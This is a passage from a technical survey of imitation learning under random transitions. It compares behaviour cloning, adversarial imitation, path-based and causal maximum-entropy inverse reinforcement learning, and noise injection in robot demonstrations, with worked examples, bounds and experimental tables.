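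The online learner has practised in these cells. Q-learning passes value back from the demonstrated pairs to the cells from which the robot can reach them, so after a slip the robot can head back towards those pairs. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of this advantage. The demonstrator always takes the same action, which moves it to one of many cells at random, so a small set of recordings misses some of those cells. A cloner that lands in a missed cell has no demonstrated action to copy. An imitator that tries to visit the same cells as the demonstrator takes the usual action there too, because that action can bring it back to cells in the recordings.

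Much of the fall in reward was unavoidable, as the last row of the table shows. At p = 0.45, even a perfect planner advances about 5 cells in 20 steps, but the demonstrator needed about 12 moves to reach the reward. The raw scores therefore have the same weakness as the losses in the 2016 grid study, and the gap between the two methods is again better evidence.

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when the learner draws the wrong conclusions from practice. They picked some cells at random and corrupted the learner's updates so that any move into one of those cells counted as a return to the bottom-left corner. The learner still did well with few such cells, but its reward fell as their number grew.

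### Why visits are harder to estimate than actions

The theory in the same paper seems to favour the cloner. It concerns a more elaborate online learner, which repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for one episode and store the result.
2. Choose a reward function under which the demonstrator's recordings earn more than the imitator's own attempts.
3. Keep every model of the transitions that explains the observed moves almost as well as the best one.
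4. Find the policy and the model, among those kept, that together promise the highest total reward.

The fourth step is deliberately optimistic, which sends the robot to places where it has little data. After the last round, the learner returns the policy from a randomly chosen round.

The number of recordings the adversarial learner needs depends on V, the variance in the demonstrator's total reward from all sources of randomness, including slips. For cloning, the variance σ² still includes only the effect of the demonstrator's own random choices. Li and colleagues use σ² for both. With total rewards between 0 and 1, a set Π of candidate policies and a set R of candidate rewards, the leading terms are as follows.

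| Demonstrator | Transitions | Recordings for cloning | Recordings for adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | random | σ² log\|Π\| / ε² | V log\|R\| / ε² |
| random | deterministic | σ² log\|Π\| / ε² | V log\|R\| / ε² |
| deterministic | random | log\|Π\| / ε | V log\|R\| / ε² |
| deterministic | deterministic | log\|Π\| / ε | log\|R\| / ε |

The methods differ in the third row. A cloner still needs only one visit to a cell to learn what a deterministic demonstrator does there, wherever the robot ends up next. An adversarial learner has to estimate how often the demonstrator visits each cell, and slips make those frequencies vary from one recording to the next. Random transitions also increase the number of practice episodes needed, which grows as 1/ε² in general. With deterministic policies and transitions, the part that comes from learning the environment grows only as 1/ε.

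#### Copying luck

An example with a robot, two rooms and two buttons shows how estimating how often a demonstrator visits each state can go wrong. The robot starts in room A or room B with equal probability. In the first step, the green button sends it to A or B at random, and the red button leaves it where it is. The robot then stays there for the remaining 19 steps of the episode, earning a reward of 1 per step in room A and 0 in room B. The demonstrator always presses green.

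Suppose that the robot ends up in B in 55 of 100 recordings. This is not unusual, since the typical error with 100 recordings is 5 percentage points. A cloner copies the demonstrator by pressing green in both rooms, so its regret is zero. An imitator that matches visits has to be in B 55% of the time to match the recordings. It can do this by pressing red in one of every five episodes that start in B. The demonstrator never pressed red, so this creates a mismatch at the first step, but it removes a mismatch at each of the other 19 steps. The imitator's expected reward falls from 9.5 to 8.55.

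Swamy and colleagues used this kind of construction to prove that plain visit matching can lose an amount proportional to H/√N with N recordings, even with only two states and two actions. Halving this loss takes four times as many recordings. Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows as 1/ε² for every imitation method, but the demonstrator in their proof acts randomly, so the bound can't explain why cloning does better in the third row.

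The imitator can avoid the mistake in the two rooms if it has an accurate simulator. It knows that the demonstrator pressed green in both rooms, so it can press green a million times in the simulator and find that the true share of B is 50%. Swamy and colleagues call this replay estimation. In the general version, the learner trains a cloner on half of the recordings and runs it in the simulator many times. In each run, the learner counts the simulated visits until the cloner reaches a state where it doesn't know the demonstrator's action. From then on, the learner uses the visits in the other half of the recordings. Then it matches the combined estimate.

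In problems with few enough states to list, the worst-case loss is proportional to H²/N for cloning and H/√N for plain matching. Replay estimation reduces this to the smaller of H^(3/2)/N and H/√N, apart from logarithmic factors. So the 1/ε² in the third row doesn't apply to every method that matches visits. Li and colleagues acknowledge faster rates for listable states but regard them as a special case.

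Replay estimation also matched the demonstrator's performance in simulated robot control when Swamy and colleagues added random noise to the environment, while plain matching did not. The idea goes back at least to a 2008 footnote by Ziebart and colleagues, who suggested removing the effect of chance from the recorded feature totals by running the learned policy in the known environment.

#### Why the online learner still won

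The rates describe how the number of recordings needed grows as the permitted regret ε shrinks, but the grid experiment had only one recording. With so little data, the cloner's main problem is the cells it has never seen, and its better rate doesn't help with those.

The sizes of the two candidate sets also matter. If a policy assigns one of four moves to each of 81 cells, log|Π| is about 112. If the reward has nine blocks, each worth 0 or 1, log|R| is about 6. We take V = 0.25, its largest possible value, and ignore constants and smaller terms.

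| Permitted regret ε | Cloning | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1,100 | about 160 |
| 0.01 | about 11,000 | about 16,000 |

If the small set of rewards contains the true one, the adversarial learner needs fewer recordings than the cloner for a rough imitation but more for a close one.

The experiment also left out the effect in the third row. Li and colleagues used the same recording at every matching probability, so the chance variation in the data did not change as the floor became more slippery. The online learner on the grid also gave fixed rewards to demonstrated pairs instead of choosing a new reward function in each round. The results are good evidence that practice helps an imitator recover from slips, but they do not show how many recordings it takes to estimate visits on a slippery floor.

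### Reading luck as choice

An imitator that infers a reward can make a different mistake by treating a lucky outcome as one the demonstrator chose. No amount of data will correct this mistake.

The mistake comes from a formula that Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008 for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. When moves are deterministic, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(total reward), so better paths are exponentially more likely and equally good paths are equally likely. For random moves, they multiplied this by the probability of each transition along the path:

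P(path) ∝ exp(total reward) × product of the transition probabilities.

They described this as an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. The approximation didn't affect their taxi results, because they modelled the Pittsburgh road network with deterministic transitions.

Suppose a safe action pays 1, and a risky action pays 2 or −2 with equal probability. The risky action is worth 0 on average. The formula gives these weights:

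- safe: e¹ = 2.72
- risky, then lucky: ½ × e² = 3.69
- risky, then unlucky: ½ × e⁻² = 0.07

The probability of the risky action is (3.69 + 0.07) / (3.69 + 0.07 + 2.72), or 58%. The model therefore predicts that the demonstrator will usually gamble, even though the safe action is better on average. It also implies that the gamble pays off 98% of the time, although the demonstrator cannot influence the coin.

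The causal-entropy model instead averages over the two outcomes before exponentiating. The risky action then has a weight of e⁰ = 1 and the safe one still has a weight of 2.72, so the probability of the risky action is 1/3.72, or 27%. In a problem with only one decision, this model gives the same probabilities as a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1.

The 2008 paper also gives an exact version of the path model, but it usually requires too much computation to be practical. This version fixes the outcome of every action in advance, works out the path probabilities in the resulting deterministic world, and averages over all such worlds. The demonstrator takes the risk with probability e²/(e² + e), or 73%, if the coin will land well, and 5% if it will land badly. The average is 39%, which is closer to 27% but still too high, because this demonstrator behaves as if it knew how the coin would land.

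#### The price of an outcome

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the error by moving the transition probabilities inside the exponential. The weight of a path becomes

exp(total reward + sum of the logarithms of the transition probabilities).

In this form, an outcome with probability q carries a penalty of −log q, as if the demonstrator could guarantee the outcome by accepting the penalty. The penalty is log 2, or 0.69, for a coin toss and 4.6 for a one-in-a-hundred chance. A 1% chance of a reward of 10 therefore scores 5.4, higher than a certain reward of 5, although the gamble is worth only 0.1 on average. In reality, no policy can make a path more likely than the least likely transition on it.

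The distortion gets worse as the demonstrator gets more reliable. If β multiplies every reward in the example, the two models predict the risky action with these probabilities:

| β | Path weighting | Causal entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 47% | 43% |
| 1 | 58% | 27% |
| 3 | 91% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.005% |

When β is small, the two models make nearly the same predictions, since both predict choices close to random. At β = 10 they assign almost all the probability to opposite actions, so the path model predicts worst for the demonstrators that make the fewest mistakes.

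#### The distorted reward

Suppose the demonstrator actually takes the gamble 27% of the time. A learner with the path model is given the gamble's rewards and has to infer the reward of the safe action. To lower its prediction from 58% to 27%, it has to raise its estimate of that reward from 1 to 2.33. The fitted model then reproduces the demonstrator's choices exactly in the training environment, so the error doesn't show there. If a new task replaces the gamble with a guaranteed reward of 2, the imitator still chooses the safe action, because it estimates that action's reward at 2.33 when the true reward is 1.

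If the learner knows the safe reward and the winning payoff but has to infer the size of the loss, the path model prevents it from attributing a demonstrator's caution to a large loss. A worse loss only shrinks the weight of the losing path, which is already close to zero. Even with an infinite loss, the lucky path has a weight of 3.69 against 2.72 for the safe action, so the predicted probability of the risky action falls only from 58.0% to 57.6%.

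### Averaging over outcomes first

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) replaced the path model with one that uses only what the demonstrator could have known at each step. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. The entropy of whole paths includes randomness from both the demonstrator's choices and the transitions. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty about each action given only the states and actions so far. The method picks the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrated feature totals.

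The policy can be computed backwards from the last step:

- value of an action = reward now + average value of the next state
- value of a state = log of the sum of exp(value of each action)
- probability of an action = exp(value of the action − value of the state)

The average in the first line accounts for the random outcome of each move, and the exponentials account for the demonstrator's choices. Replacing the logarithm of the sum with a maximum turns the first two lines into ordinary optimal planning. When moves are deterministic, there is nothing to average over, and the model gives exactly the same path probabilities as the 2008 formula.

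The causal model therefore keeps one advantage of weighting whole paths. In an example from the 2008 paper, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. A Boltzmann demonstrator compares only the best route down each road, so it takes each first road half the time. The separate route then has a probability of 50%, and the two that share a road have 25% each. The causal model values the shared road more because it leads to two good routes, so it gives each route a probability of one third.

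Ziebart and colleagues also proved a guarantee for the causal model that the path model lacks. It concerns a game in which an opponent picks any demonstrator with the right feature totals, and a predictor assigns probabilities to the actions, seeing each state only as it occurs. The causal model has the lowest worst-case log loss in this game. The adversarial learner in the 2016 grid study is based on a similar game, but with distance as the loss.

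They tested the method on a simulated helicopter with random dynamics. They took an optimal controller for hovering, added noise to its actions, and recorded five trajectories of 100 steps. Maximum margin planning again learned a poor controller from an imperfect demonstrator. The controller from the causal model had a lower cost than the demonstrations themselves. The method guarantees a controller at least as good as the demonstrator when the cost is quadratic, as it is in this task. But the test compared the causal model with margin planning, not with the path model, so it is better evidence about noisy actions than about the benefit of averaging over outcomes.

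### The RiskyPath test

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, compared the two entropy models directly. DERAIL is a set of small tasks that each check for one kind of failure, and its RiskyPath task checks whether a method can handle random transitions. The robot has five steps and two ways to reach a goal:

- The safe route passes through an intermediate state, where the robot can also wait.
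- The shortcut leads straight to the goal half the time and to a trap the other half.

The robot stays in the goal or the trap once it gets there. Each step in the goal gives a reward of 1, and each step in the trap gives −100. If an episode consists of the starting state and four more states, the safe route earns a total reward of 3 and the shortcut averages −198.

The demonstrator is optimal and always takes the safe route without waiting. It is possible to work out how well the path model could ever explain this. Let d be the inferred reward for a step in the goal minus that for a step in the intermediate state, and give the trap such a low reward that its paths have no weight. Relative to the demonstrator's route, which has a weight of 1, the alternatives have these weights:

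- waiting for one, two or three steps: e^(−d), e^(−2d) and e^(−3d)
- taking the shortcut and being lucky: ½e^d

A large d makes the shortcut attractive, and a small d makes waiting attractive. The best compromise is d = 0.8, where the alternatives together are about 1.85 times as likely as the demonstrator's route, giving that route a probability of 1/2.85, or 35%. The demonstrator takes this route every time, but no reward that depends only on the state can give it a higher probability. The causal model avoids this conflict because a very low reward for the trap rules out the shortcut and a large d rules out waiting. It can therefore bring the probability of the demonstrator's route arbitrarily close to 100%.

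Freire and colleagues ran each method with 15 random seeds and 500,000 time steps, and supplied demonstrations of the same length. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 1. The causal model did well, but the path model did poorly. A shortage of data can't explain the path model's poor scores, because the demonstrations contained 500,000 steps of optimal behaviour in a world of four states.

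Cloning and the adversarial methods also avoided the problem. Freire and colleagues attribute this to the methods' use of individual state-action pairs rather than whole paths. A cloner, for instance, learns to copy the safe action that the demonstrator always takes at the start, without inferring anything about the trap.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents a version of the path formula for environments with random transitions, while *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the formula creates a bias towards risk. Some later methods for large problems inherited the assumption behind it. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that guided cost learning, which estimates the path model from samples, is well founded only for deterministic transitions. Many of the main theorems about adversarial inverse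 reinforcement learning also hold only for deterministic transitions. This method trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the imitator's and derives a reward from the classifier.

These methods are popular partly because they do not need to know the transition probabilities, but averaging over outcomes requires them. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) describes two ways to handle this. A learner can sample enough to cover all the possible outcomes, which is demanding when there are many states and actions, or it can estimate the transition probabilities and build them into the reward. The paper uses the second approach, with a causal-entropy method that learns a model of the environment alongside the reward.

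## Noise in robot demonstrations

On a grid, a slip puts the robot in one of a few neighbouring cells, and a handful of recordings may cover them all. A robot arm moves through a continuous space and almost never returns to exactly the same state, so its imitator has to act in states that only resemble the recorded ones. Disturbances during the recordings can then be useful, because the imitator can learn from them how to recover from its own small errors. Whether they help depends largely on how many recordings there are and whether the recorded actions stay correct.

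### Action divergence and transition diversity

In *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) call a dataset good if an imitator trained on it visits much the same states as the demonstrator. They trace differences in the states visited to two properties, action divergence and transition diversity. Action divergence is the distance between the imitator's and the demonstrator's action probabilities in a given state. It can be large because the imitator has too little data or because the demonstrator acts inconsistently. Transition diversity is the variety of states that can follow a given state under a given policy, including variety from random transitions.

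Their main bound shows how action divergence builds up over an episode of H steps:

divergence between visits ≤ (1/H) × Σₜ (H − t) × (average action divergence at step t),

where t runs from 0 to H − 1 and both divergences are Kullback–Leibler divergences. The weight H − t is the time remaining, because an early difference in actions can shift every later state. With H = 100, an action divergence of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the bound if it occurs only at the first step, but 0.0001 if it occurs only at the last. If it occurs at every step, the bound is about 0.5.

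The average is over the states the imitator visits, but cloning reduces the divergence only in the states the demonstrator visited. Random transitions can increase or reduce the overlap between these two sets of states.

### Wide coverage and thin coverage

Suppose a random disturbance is equally likely to push the robot into any of k small regions, and the imitator has learned how to act in a region only if some recording includes it. After N recorded pushes, the probability that a new push lands in a recorded region is 1 − (1 − 1/k)^N.

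| Regions the noise can reach | 10 recordings | 1,000 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 69% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 10% | almost 100% |
| 900 | 1% | 67% |

Noisier demonstrations spread over more regions of the state space. Doubling the width of the scatter multiplies the number of regions by 4 on a flat surface and by 64 if the state has six coordinates, so a small dataset soon has too few examples in each region.

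Belkhale and colleagues derive a similar formula for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the imitator can handle any state within ε of a recorded one in each of d coordinates, they put the probability of coverage at

1 − (1 − erf(ε/2σ)^d)^N,

where erf(ε/2σ) is the chance that two independent draws lie within ε of each other on one coordinate. The formula treats the N comparisons as independent, although they all involve the same new state, so it overstates coverage. The direction of the effect is still right.

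The analysis so far assumes the imitator is perfect wherever it has data, so noise can only hurt. A real imitator also makes small errors, and if the recordings contain no scatter, even a tiny error leads to a state they don't cover. Belkhale and colleagues therefore consider a second case, in which the imitator can handle any state inside the range that the recordings span. With ten recordings of a single coordinate, if the imitator's errors scatter the next state three times as widely as the random transitions do, that state falls inside the recorded range about 40% of the time. If the transitions become noisy enough to match the imitator's errors, this rises to about 75%, even though the extra noise also affects the imitator.

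### Adding noise to robot datasets

Belkhale and colleagues tested these ideas on two simulated tasks with scripted demonstrators. In PMObstacle, a point must reach a target without hitting an obstacle. In Square, a robot arm must pick up a square nut and fit it onto a peg. They added Gaussian noise either to the transitions ("system noise") or to the demonstrator's actions ("policy noise") and trained a cloner on the resulting demonstrations. Policy noise also made the recorded actions wrong.

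On PMObstacle, the same level of either noise scattered the states equally widely, so the comparison isolates the effect of the wrong actions. These are the success rates when the researchers tested the cloner with a system noise of 0.01:

| Noise in the recordings | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System noise, 1,000 recordings | 97.7% | 98.7% | 98.3% | 100% |
| System noise, 10 recordings | 90.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
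| Policy noise, 1,000 recordings | 94.0% | 87.7% | 97.0% | 86.7% |
| Policy noise, 10 recordings | 78.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 88.3% |

With system noise of at least 0.02, the cloner did as well with ten recordings as with a thousand. Policy noise gave lower success rates than system noise throughout. The difference was generally larger with ten recordings, because the cloner had few examples with which to average out the wrong actions. Adding system noise removed most of the damage from policy noise. With system noise fixed at 0.03, the cloner trained on ten recordings succeeded at least 95% of the time at every level of policy noise.

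Square is harder, and here system noise helped only up to a point. The researchers tested these cloners with a system noise of 0.05:

| System noise in the recordings | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 recordings | 55.7% | 69.7% | 67.7% | 47.0% | 31.3% |
| 50 recordings | 40.0% | 42.3% | 70.0% | 57.3% | 30.0% |

The experiment is good evidence that there can be too much noise, but weaker evidence about why. Belkhale and colleagues attribute the fall in performance at high noise to thin coverage. If that were the whole explanation, performance with the smaller dataset should fall at lower noise levels and by a larger amount. But the best noise level for the smaller dataset was no lower than for the larger one, and at a noise of 0.4 both did about equally badly.

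The comparison with policy noise is also less clear on Square. A policy noise of 0.02 scatters the states about as widely as a system noise of 0.2. In tests with a system noise of 0.2, the cloner trained on 200 recordings with policy noise succeeded 73.0% of the time, against 82.0% for the one trained with system noise. With 50 recordings, the gap grew to 49.3% against 69.7%. However, if the same tenfold ratio holds at lower noise levels, policy noise sometimes did better. In tests with a system noise of 0.05, the cloner trained on 200 recordings with a policy noise of 0.01 succeeded 80.7% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the one trained with a system noise of 0.1.

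Recordings by people are harder to interpret because many things vary at once. In a version of Square with human demonstrators, cloning succeeded 58% of the time with 200 recordings from a proficient operator, averaging 150 steps each, and 2% of the time with 100 recordings from the least skilled group, averaging 350 steps each. The measured variance of actions in nearby states was slightly lower in the group's recordings, even though these operators used visibly different strategies, such as gripping different parts of the nut. A measure based on single steps evidently misses some kinds of inconsistency.

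### When the demonstrator sees more than the imitator

An imitator may fail to copy a demonstrator because it lacks information the demonstrator has. In privileged expert distillation, engineers use a simulator to train a demonstrator that receives the exact position and speed of every joint, then train an imitator to copy it using only camera images. This separates learning to move from learning to interpret images, but the imitator must infer the joint positions and speeds from the images.

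Random transitions make that inference harder. Suppose the robot is in one of two states, and each image shows the wrong one 10% of the time. If transitions are deterministic, the imitator can work out what each earlier image implies about the current state, and a majority vote over five images is wrong only 0.9% of the time. If the state instead changes completely at random after every step, earlier images are useless. The imitator then misjudges the state 10% of the time and gets through 20 steps without a misjudgement in only 12% of episodes. More demonstrations cannot help, because the images don't contain the missing information.

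Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, proved a general version of this contrast. In their model, an observation identifies the hidden state except with probability δ. With deterministic transitions, S possible states and the last L observations to go on, the imitator's loss of reward is at most of order

δ + H√S × (8δ)^(L/2).

The first term comes mainly from the opening steps, when the imitator has seen little. The second shrinks as the imitator remembers more images, by a factor of about 3.5 per image if δ = 0.01. In some problems with random transitions, the behaviour of every such imitator differs from the demonstrator's by an amount of order δH, up to a fixed limit, whatever the value of L.

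The experiments used simulated walking tasks and an imitation method called DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced. Like NAIL, DAgger has the demonstrator label the states that the imitator reaches. With deterministic transitions, DAgger matched or beat reinforcement learning from images alone on all three tasks and converged faster. Song and colleagues then added Gaussian motor noise to every action of a walking humanoid and a walking dog. As this noise increased, reinforcement learning generally improved relative to DAgger, and it outperformed DAgger at the higher noise levels. Giving DAgger more images did not help.

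#### A demonstrator trained for worse conditions

Song and colleagues trained demonstrators with motor noise of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, then had imitators copy each one in an environment with a noise of 0.2. Imitators of some demonstrators trained with more noise earned more reward than imitators of the demonstrator trained at the matching level of 0.2. The margin was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog. Those noisier demonstrators' actions were also easier to predict from the images.

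Wider coverage can't be the main explanation, because DAgger already collects labels in the states that the imitator reaches. Song and colleagues suggest that motor noise makes the demonstrator smoother, meaning that it acts similarly in states that the imitator cannot tell apart. Suppose any steering angle from −5° to 5° works in one state, and any from −4° to 6° works in another that looks the same. A demonstrator trained without noise could choose −5° in the first and 6° in the second, 11° apart. If noise can shift each action by up to 4°, the only safe choices are −1° to 1° in the first state and 0° to 2° in the second, so the two actions differ by at most 3°. With noise above 5°, no angle is safe and the advantage may disappear. Song and colleagues offer a similar model as a possible mechanism and acknowledge that it does not guarantee better imitation.

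When the environment had no motor noise, the imitator did best by copying the demonstrator trained without noise. This fits the explanation, because an imitator that can infer the state from successive images has less need for a demonstrator that treats similar states alike.

### Disturbing the action but keeping the label

Noise injection lets roboticists get the benefit of random transitions without the wrong labels that policy noise produces. While the demonstrator controls the robot, the system adds a random disturbance to each action before the robot executes it, but records the action the demonstrator intended. The demonstrator sees where the disturbance has pushed the robot and steers back, so the recordings contain corrections as well as smooth progress.

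A one-dimensional balancing task shows why these corrections matter. Let x be the robot's distance from its balance point and u its push, with

next x = 2x + u.

Without a push, the deviation x from the balance point doubles at each step. The demonstrator applies a push u = −1.5x, which halves the deviation instead. If every recording starts exactly at the balance point, x and u are zero throughout. An imitator that never pushes fits these recordings perfectly, but under its control a deviation of 0.001 grows to more than 1 in ten steps.

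Adding a small random disturbance z to each executed push moves the robot off the balance point, and the demonstrator responds. If the label is the intended push, the imitator can recover u = −1.5x from a single step where x is not zero, provided it knows that the push is proportional to x. If the label is the disturbed push, −1.5x + z, the imitator needs about 75 recorded steps to estimate the factor to within about 0.1. Larger disturbances do not reduce the number of steps needed, because they scatter the labels as much as the states.

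#### Why continuous actions need this more

Foster and colleagues showed that cloning need not get worse with the horizon. Their result relies on counting the trips on which the imitator disagrees with the demonstrator at least once. With continuous actions, almost every trip contains some tiny disagreement, so that count is no longer useful, and the imitator's performance depends on whether the tiny errors grow.

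In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the errors of an imitator with a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the robot is stable without any control. If the robot is unstable, no method that learns only from undisturbed recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. But they also proved that plain cloning limits the growth of errors if the recorded states are spread widely enough.

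Noise injection is a way to obtain that spread. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analysed a simple version that collects all the data before training starts:

1. Record some trajectories without any disturbance.
2. Record the rest while adding σz to each executed action, where σ sets the size of the noise and z is a random point inside a ball of radius 1.
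3. Label every state with the demonstrator's intended action, and clone the combined data.

With equal shares of the two kinds of trajectory, they proved that

trajectory error ≤ constant × (H/σ²) × cloning error on the combined data.

Both errors are squared distances, summed over the episode. The factor of H is far smaller than exponential growth would produce. If errors doubled at each step, 20 steps would multiply them by about a million.

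The result holds under several assumptions. The transitions must change smoothly with the state and action, and both policies must be smooth. The robot may be unstable on its own, but under the demonstrator's control the effect of any disturbance must die away exponentially, as it does in the balancing task. The noise must also stay below a limit that depends on how smooth the system is. Zhang and colleagues point out that some controllers are not smooth and that noise spread evenly in all directions may be undesirable for robots doing very delicate work.

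Injected noise affects the robot through its actions, just as the imitator's mistakes do. The noise therefore spreads the states most in the directions in which mistakes would grow fastest, which is also where the imitator most needs examples. As a result, the noise does not have to push the robot in every possible direction.

#### Why disturbed recordings alone are not enough

If an imitator is trained only on disturbed trajectories, its training data may never include the demonstrator's normal path. The problem is worst when an action has many components. A disturbance drawn uniformly from a 17-dimensional ball falls within half the radius of the center only about once in 130,000 draws. Almost every disturbance is therefore close to full size, and the recorded states form a shell around the normal path, with almost none near the path itself.

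If C limits how sharply a policy can bend, two smooth policies can agree on that shell and still differ by roughly Cσ² at its centre. Zhang and colleagues proved that the squared trajectory error can then be at least of order C²σ⁴, with high probability unless the number of recordings is enormous. Doubling the noise multiplies this lower bound by 16. In their construction, a single undisturbed trajectory is enough to tell the two policies apart, which is why the method records both disturbed and undisturbed trajectories.

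If all the data came from disturbed trajectories, engineers would have to keep the noise small to limit this error, but the imitator would then see few corrections. The mixture allows larger noise, which improved performance in the experiments, within limits.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking and running robots, with pre-trained policies as demonstrators. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, they compared training on the intended actions with training on the disturbed ones. At a noise level of 1, which shifted each of the six action components by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, training on the disturbed actions led to very poor performance. Training on the intended actions improved performance, even though the robot's movements had been disturbed just as much. The share of undisturbed recordings mattered little once there were enough disturbed ones. Noise injection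 performed about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the demonstrator during training.

### Disturbing a human operator

A scripted demonstrator corrects every disturbance instantly, but a person may overreact or get tired. In *DART*, an early study of noise injection for robot imitation, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) tested the method with four people who taught a robot to push clutter aside and reach a mustard bottle. Each person first gave ten undisturbed demonstrations. The researchers trained a policy on these, measured how its actions differed from the person's, and shaped the noise to resemble those errors. After 30 more demonstrations per method, cloning succeeded 49% of the time without noise and 79% with it. When the researchers doubled the target for the noise, the success rate was 72%, perhaps because the disturbances were too large for the operators.

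Laskey and colleagues also found that noise of equal strength in all directions worked poorly in simulation, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. The size of the noise may explain the difference. On HalfCheetah, Laskey and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each action component, more than twice the level that Zhang and colleagues considered large.

More recent tests on real robots have had mixed results. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Data Inoculation*, had three operators guide a robot arm through three precise tasks. They compared undisturbed control with random noise and with disturbances from a second policy, which the system trained during data collection to help complete the task. That policy was inaccurate at first, and the researchers expected its errors to resemble those of the eventual imitator. Cloning then gave these success rates:

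| Task | Undisturbed | Random noise | Learned disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cable through a narrow port | 37% | 48% | 66% |
| Balance two cubes on a third | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| Remove a key from a keyboard | 63% | 69% | 72% |

The standard errors range from 3 to 9 percentage points, so the improvements from random noise could be due to chance. When the researchers used the data for a form of reinforcement learning, random noise clearly helped on the cable task, raising success from 35% to 56%. On the keyboard task, success was lower with noise, at 67% instead of 81%.

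In the cube task, nearly all failures happen when the arm places and releases the cubes. With random noise, many of the operator's corrections came afterwards, while the arm was moving away, which may be why random noise wastes some of the operator's effort. With learned disturbances, most corrections came during placement. Li and colleagues held each disturbance steady for half a second, because people could not react usefully when its direction changed more often.

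Other methods do not disturb the operator. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) describes one that adds noise to the states after recording and generates paths back to the demonstrated route. It uses a simulator to match the noise to the imitator's likely errors. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) describes another that learns which observations and actions occur together in the demonstrations and generates new pairs from that model. This method needs no extra recordings or hand-set noise level.

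## What a larger state space does to each kind of learner

An imitator controlling a robot arm can act in states it has never seen because similar states usually require similar actions. A cloner that stores a separate action for each state can't generalize this way, so each cell added to a grid gives it another action to learn. An imitator that infers seven cost weights has seven unknowns whatever the grid's size, but more states can still hurt it in other ways.

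### States that no recording visits

Suppose the demonstrator is equally likely to be in any of S states, and the cloner trains on N independent visits. The chance that a particular state appears in none of them is (1 − 1/S)^N. This is also the expected share of states for which the cloner has no demonstrated action.

| Side of the grid | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 25 | 49 | 81 | 121 | 225 |
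| Share never seen in 100 visits | 2% | 13% | 29% | 44% | 64% |
| Visits needed to reduce the share to 5% | 74 | 146 | 242 | 361 | 673 |

A cloner needs an average of about three visits per state to cover 95% of the states, so the amount of data it needs grows in proportion to the number of states.

Real trajectories differ from this model in two ways. Successive cells in a trip are neighbours, so ten visits from one trip usually cover less of the grid than ten independent ones. The demonstrator also visits some cells more often than others. States missing from the recordings tend to be ones it rarely enters, which makes the gaps less harmful, but many rare states can add up. Suppose a demonstrator on the 25-cell grid spends 76% of its time in one cell and about 1% in each of the others. After 100 visits, the unseen cells account for about 9% of its time, compared with 2% if it visited all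 the cells equally.

The expected share of time in unseen states is at most 0.37 × S/N, however often the demonstrator visits each state. A state with probability p contributes p(1 − p)^N to this share. That contribution is largest when p is about 1/N and never exceeds 0.37/N, so summing over all S states gives the bound.

Cloning of this kind would have been much harder in the 2016 grid study, because the right move depended on both the robot's cell and the target, which changed with each task. A table with one entry for each pair of cell and target has 600 entries on the smallest grid, 6,480 on the 9 × 9 grid and 50,400 on the largest. At about 10 steps per trip, 100 recordings could fill at most about 1,000 entries. Even those would be unreliable, because the hidden costs also changed between tasks.

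### How missing states reduce the reward

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, turned this argument into a bound on regret. They assume that the demonstrator is deterministic, that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that the cloner stores a separate action for each state at each step of the episode. Its expected regret is then at most of order

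SH² / N,

where N is now the number of recorded trajectories. The bound has three parts:

- S/N limits the chance that, at a given step, the demonstrator is in a state that no recording reached at that step.
- One factor of H counts the steps at which this can happen.
- The other is the reward at stake, since a wrong action can cost the robot everything it would have earned in the rest of the episode.

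Ignoring constants, the formula puts the number of recordings that keep regret below a tenth of the largest possible reward at about 2,000 on the 5 × 5 grid, 13,000 on the 9 × 9 grid and 63,000 on the 15 × 15 grid. The roughly 32-fold increase from the smallest grid to the largest is the product of a factor of 9 from the extra states and a factor of 3.5 from the longer horizon.

In the worst case, no imitator can do better than this order. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this with an environment where the demonstrator's action always leads to a new state drawn from a fixed distribution, and any other action leads to a dead end with no further reward. One state is common and the others each have a probability of about 1/N, much like the uneven visits in the 25-cell example. After N recordings, about 37% of the rare states are missing from the data at any given step, so the imitator has to guess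 in those states.

Letting the imitator question the demonstrator doesn't help in this environment. Here, unlike in the noisy corridor, the imitator can reach new states only by taking the demonstrator's actions, so it learns no more from a practice episode than from another recording.

#### Sharing actions across steps

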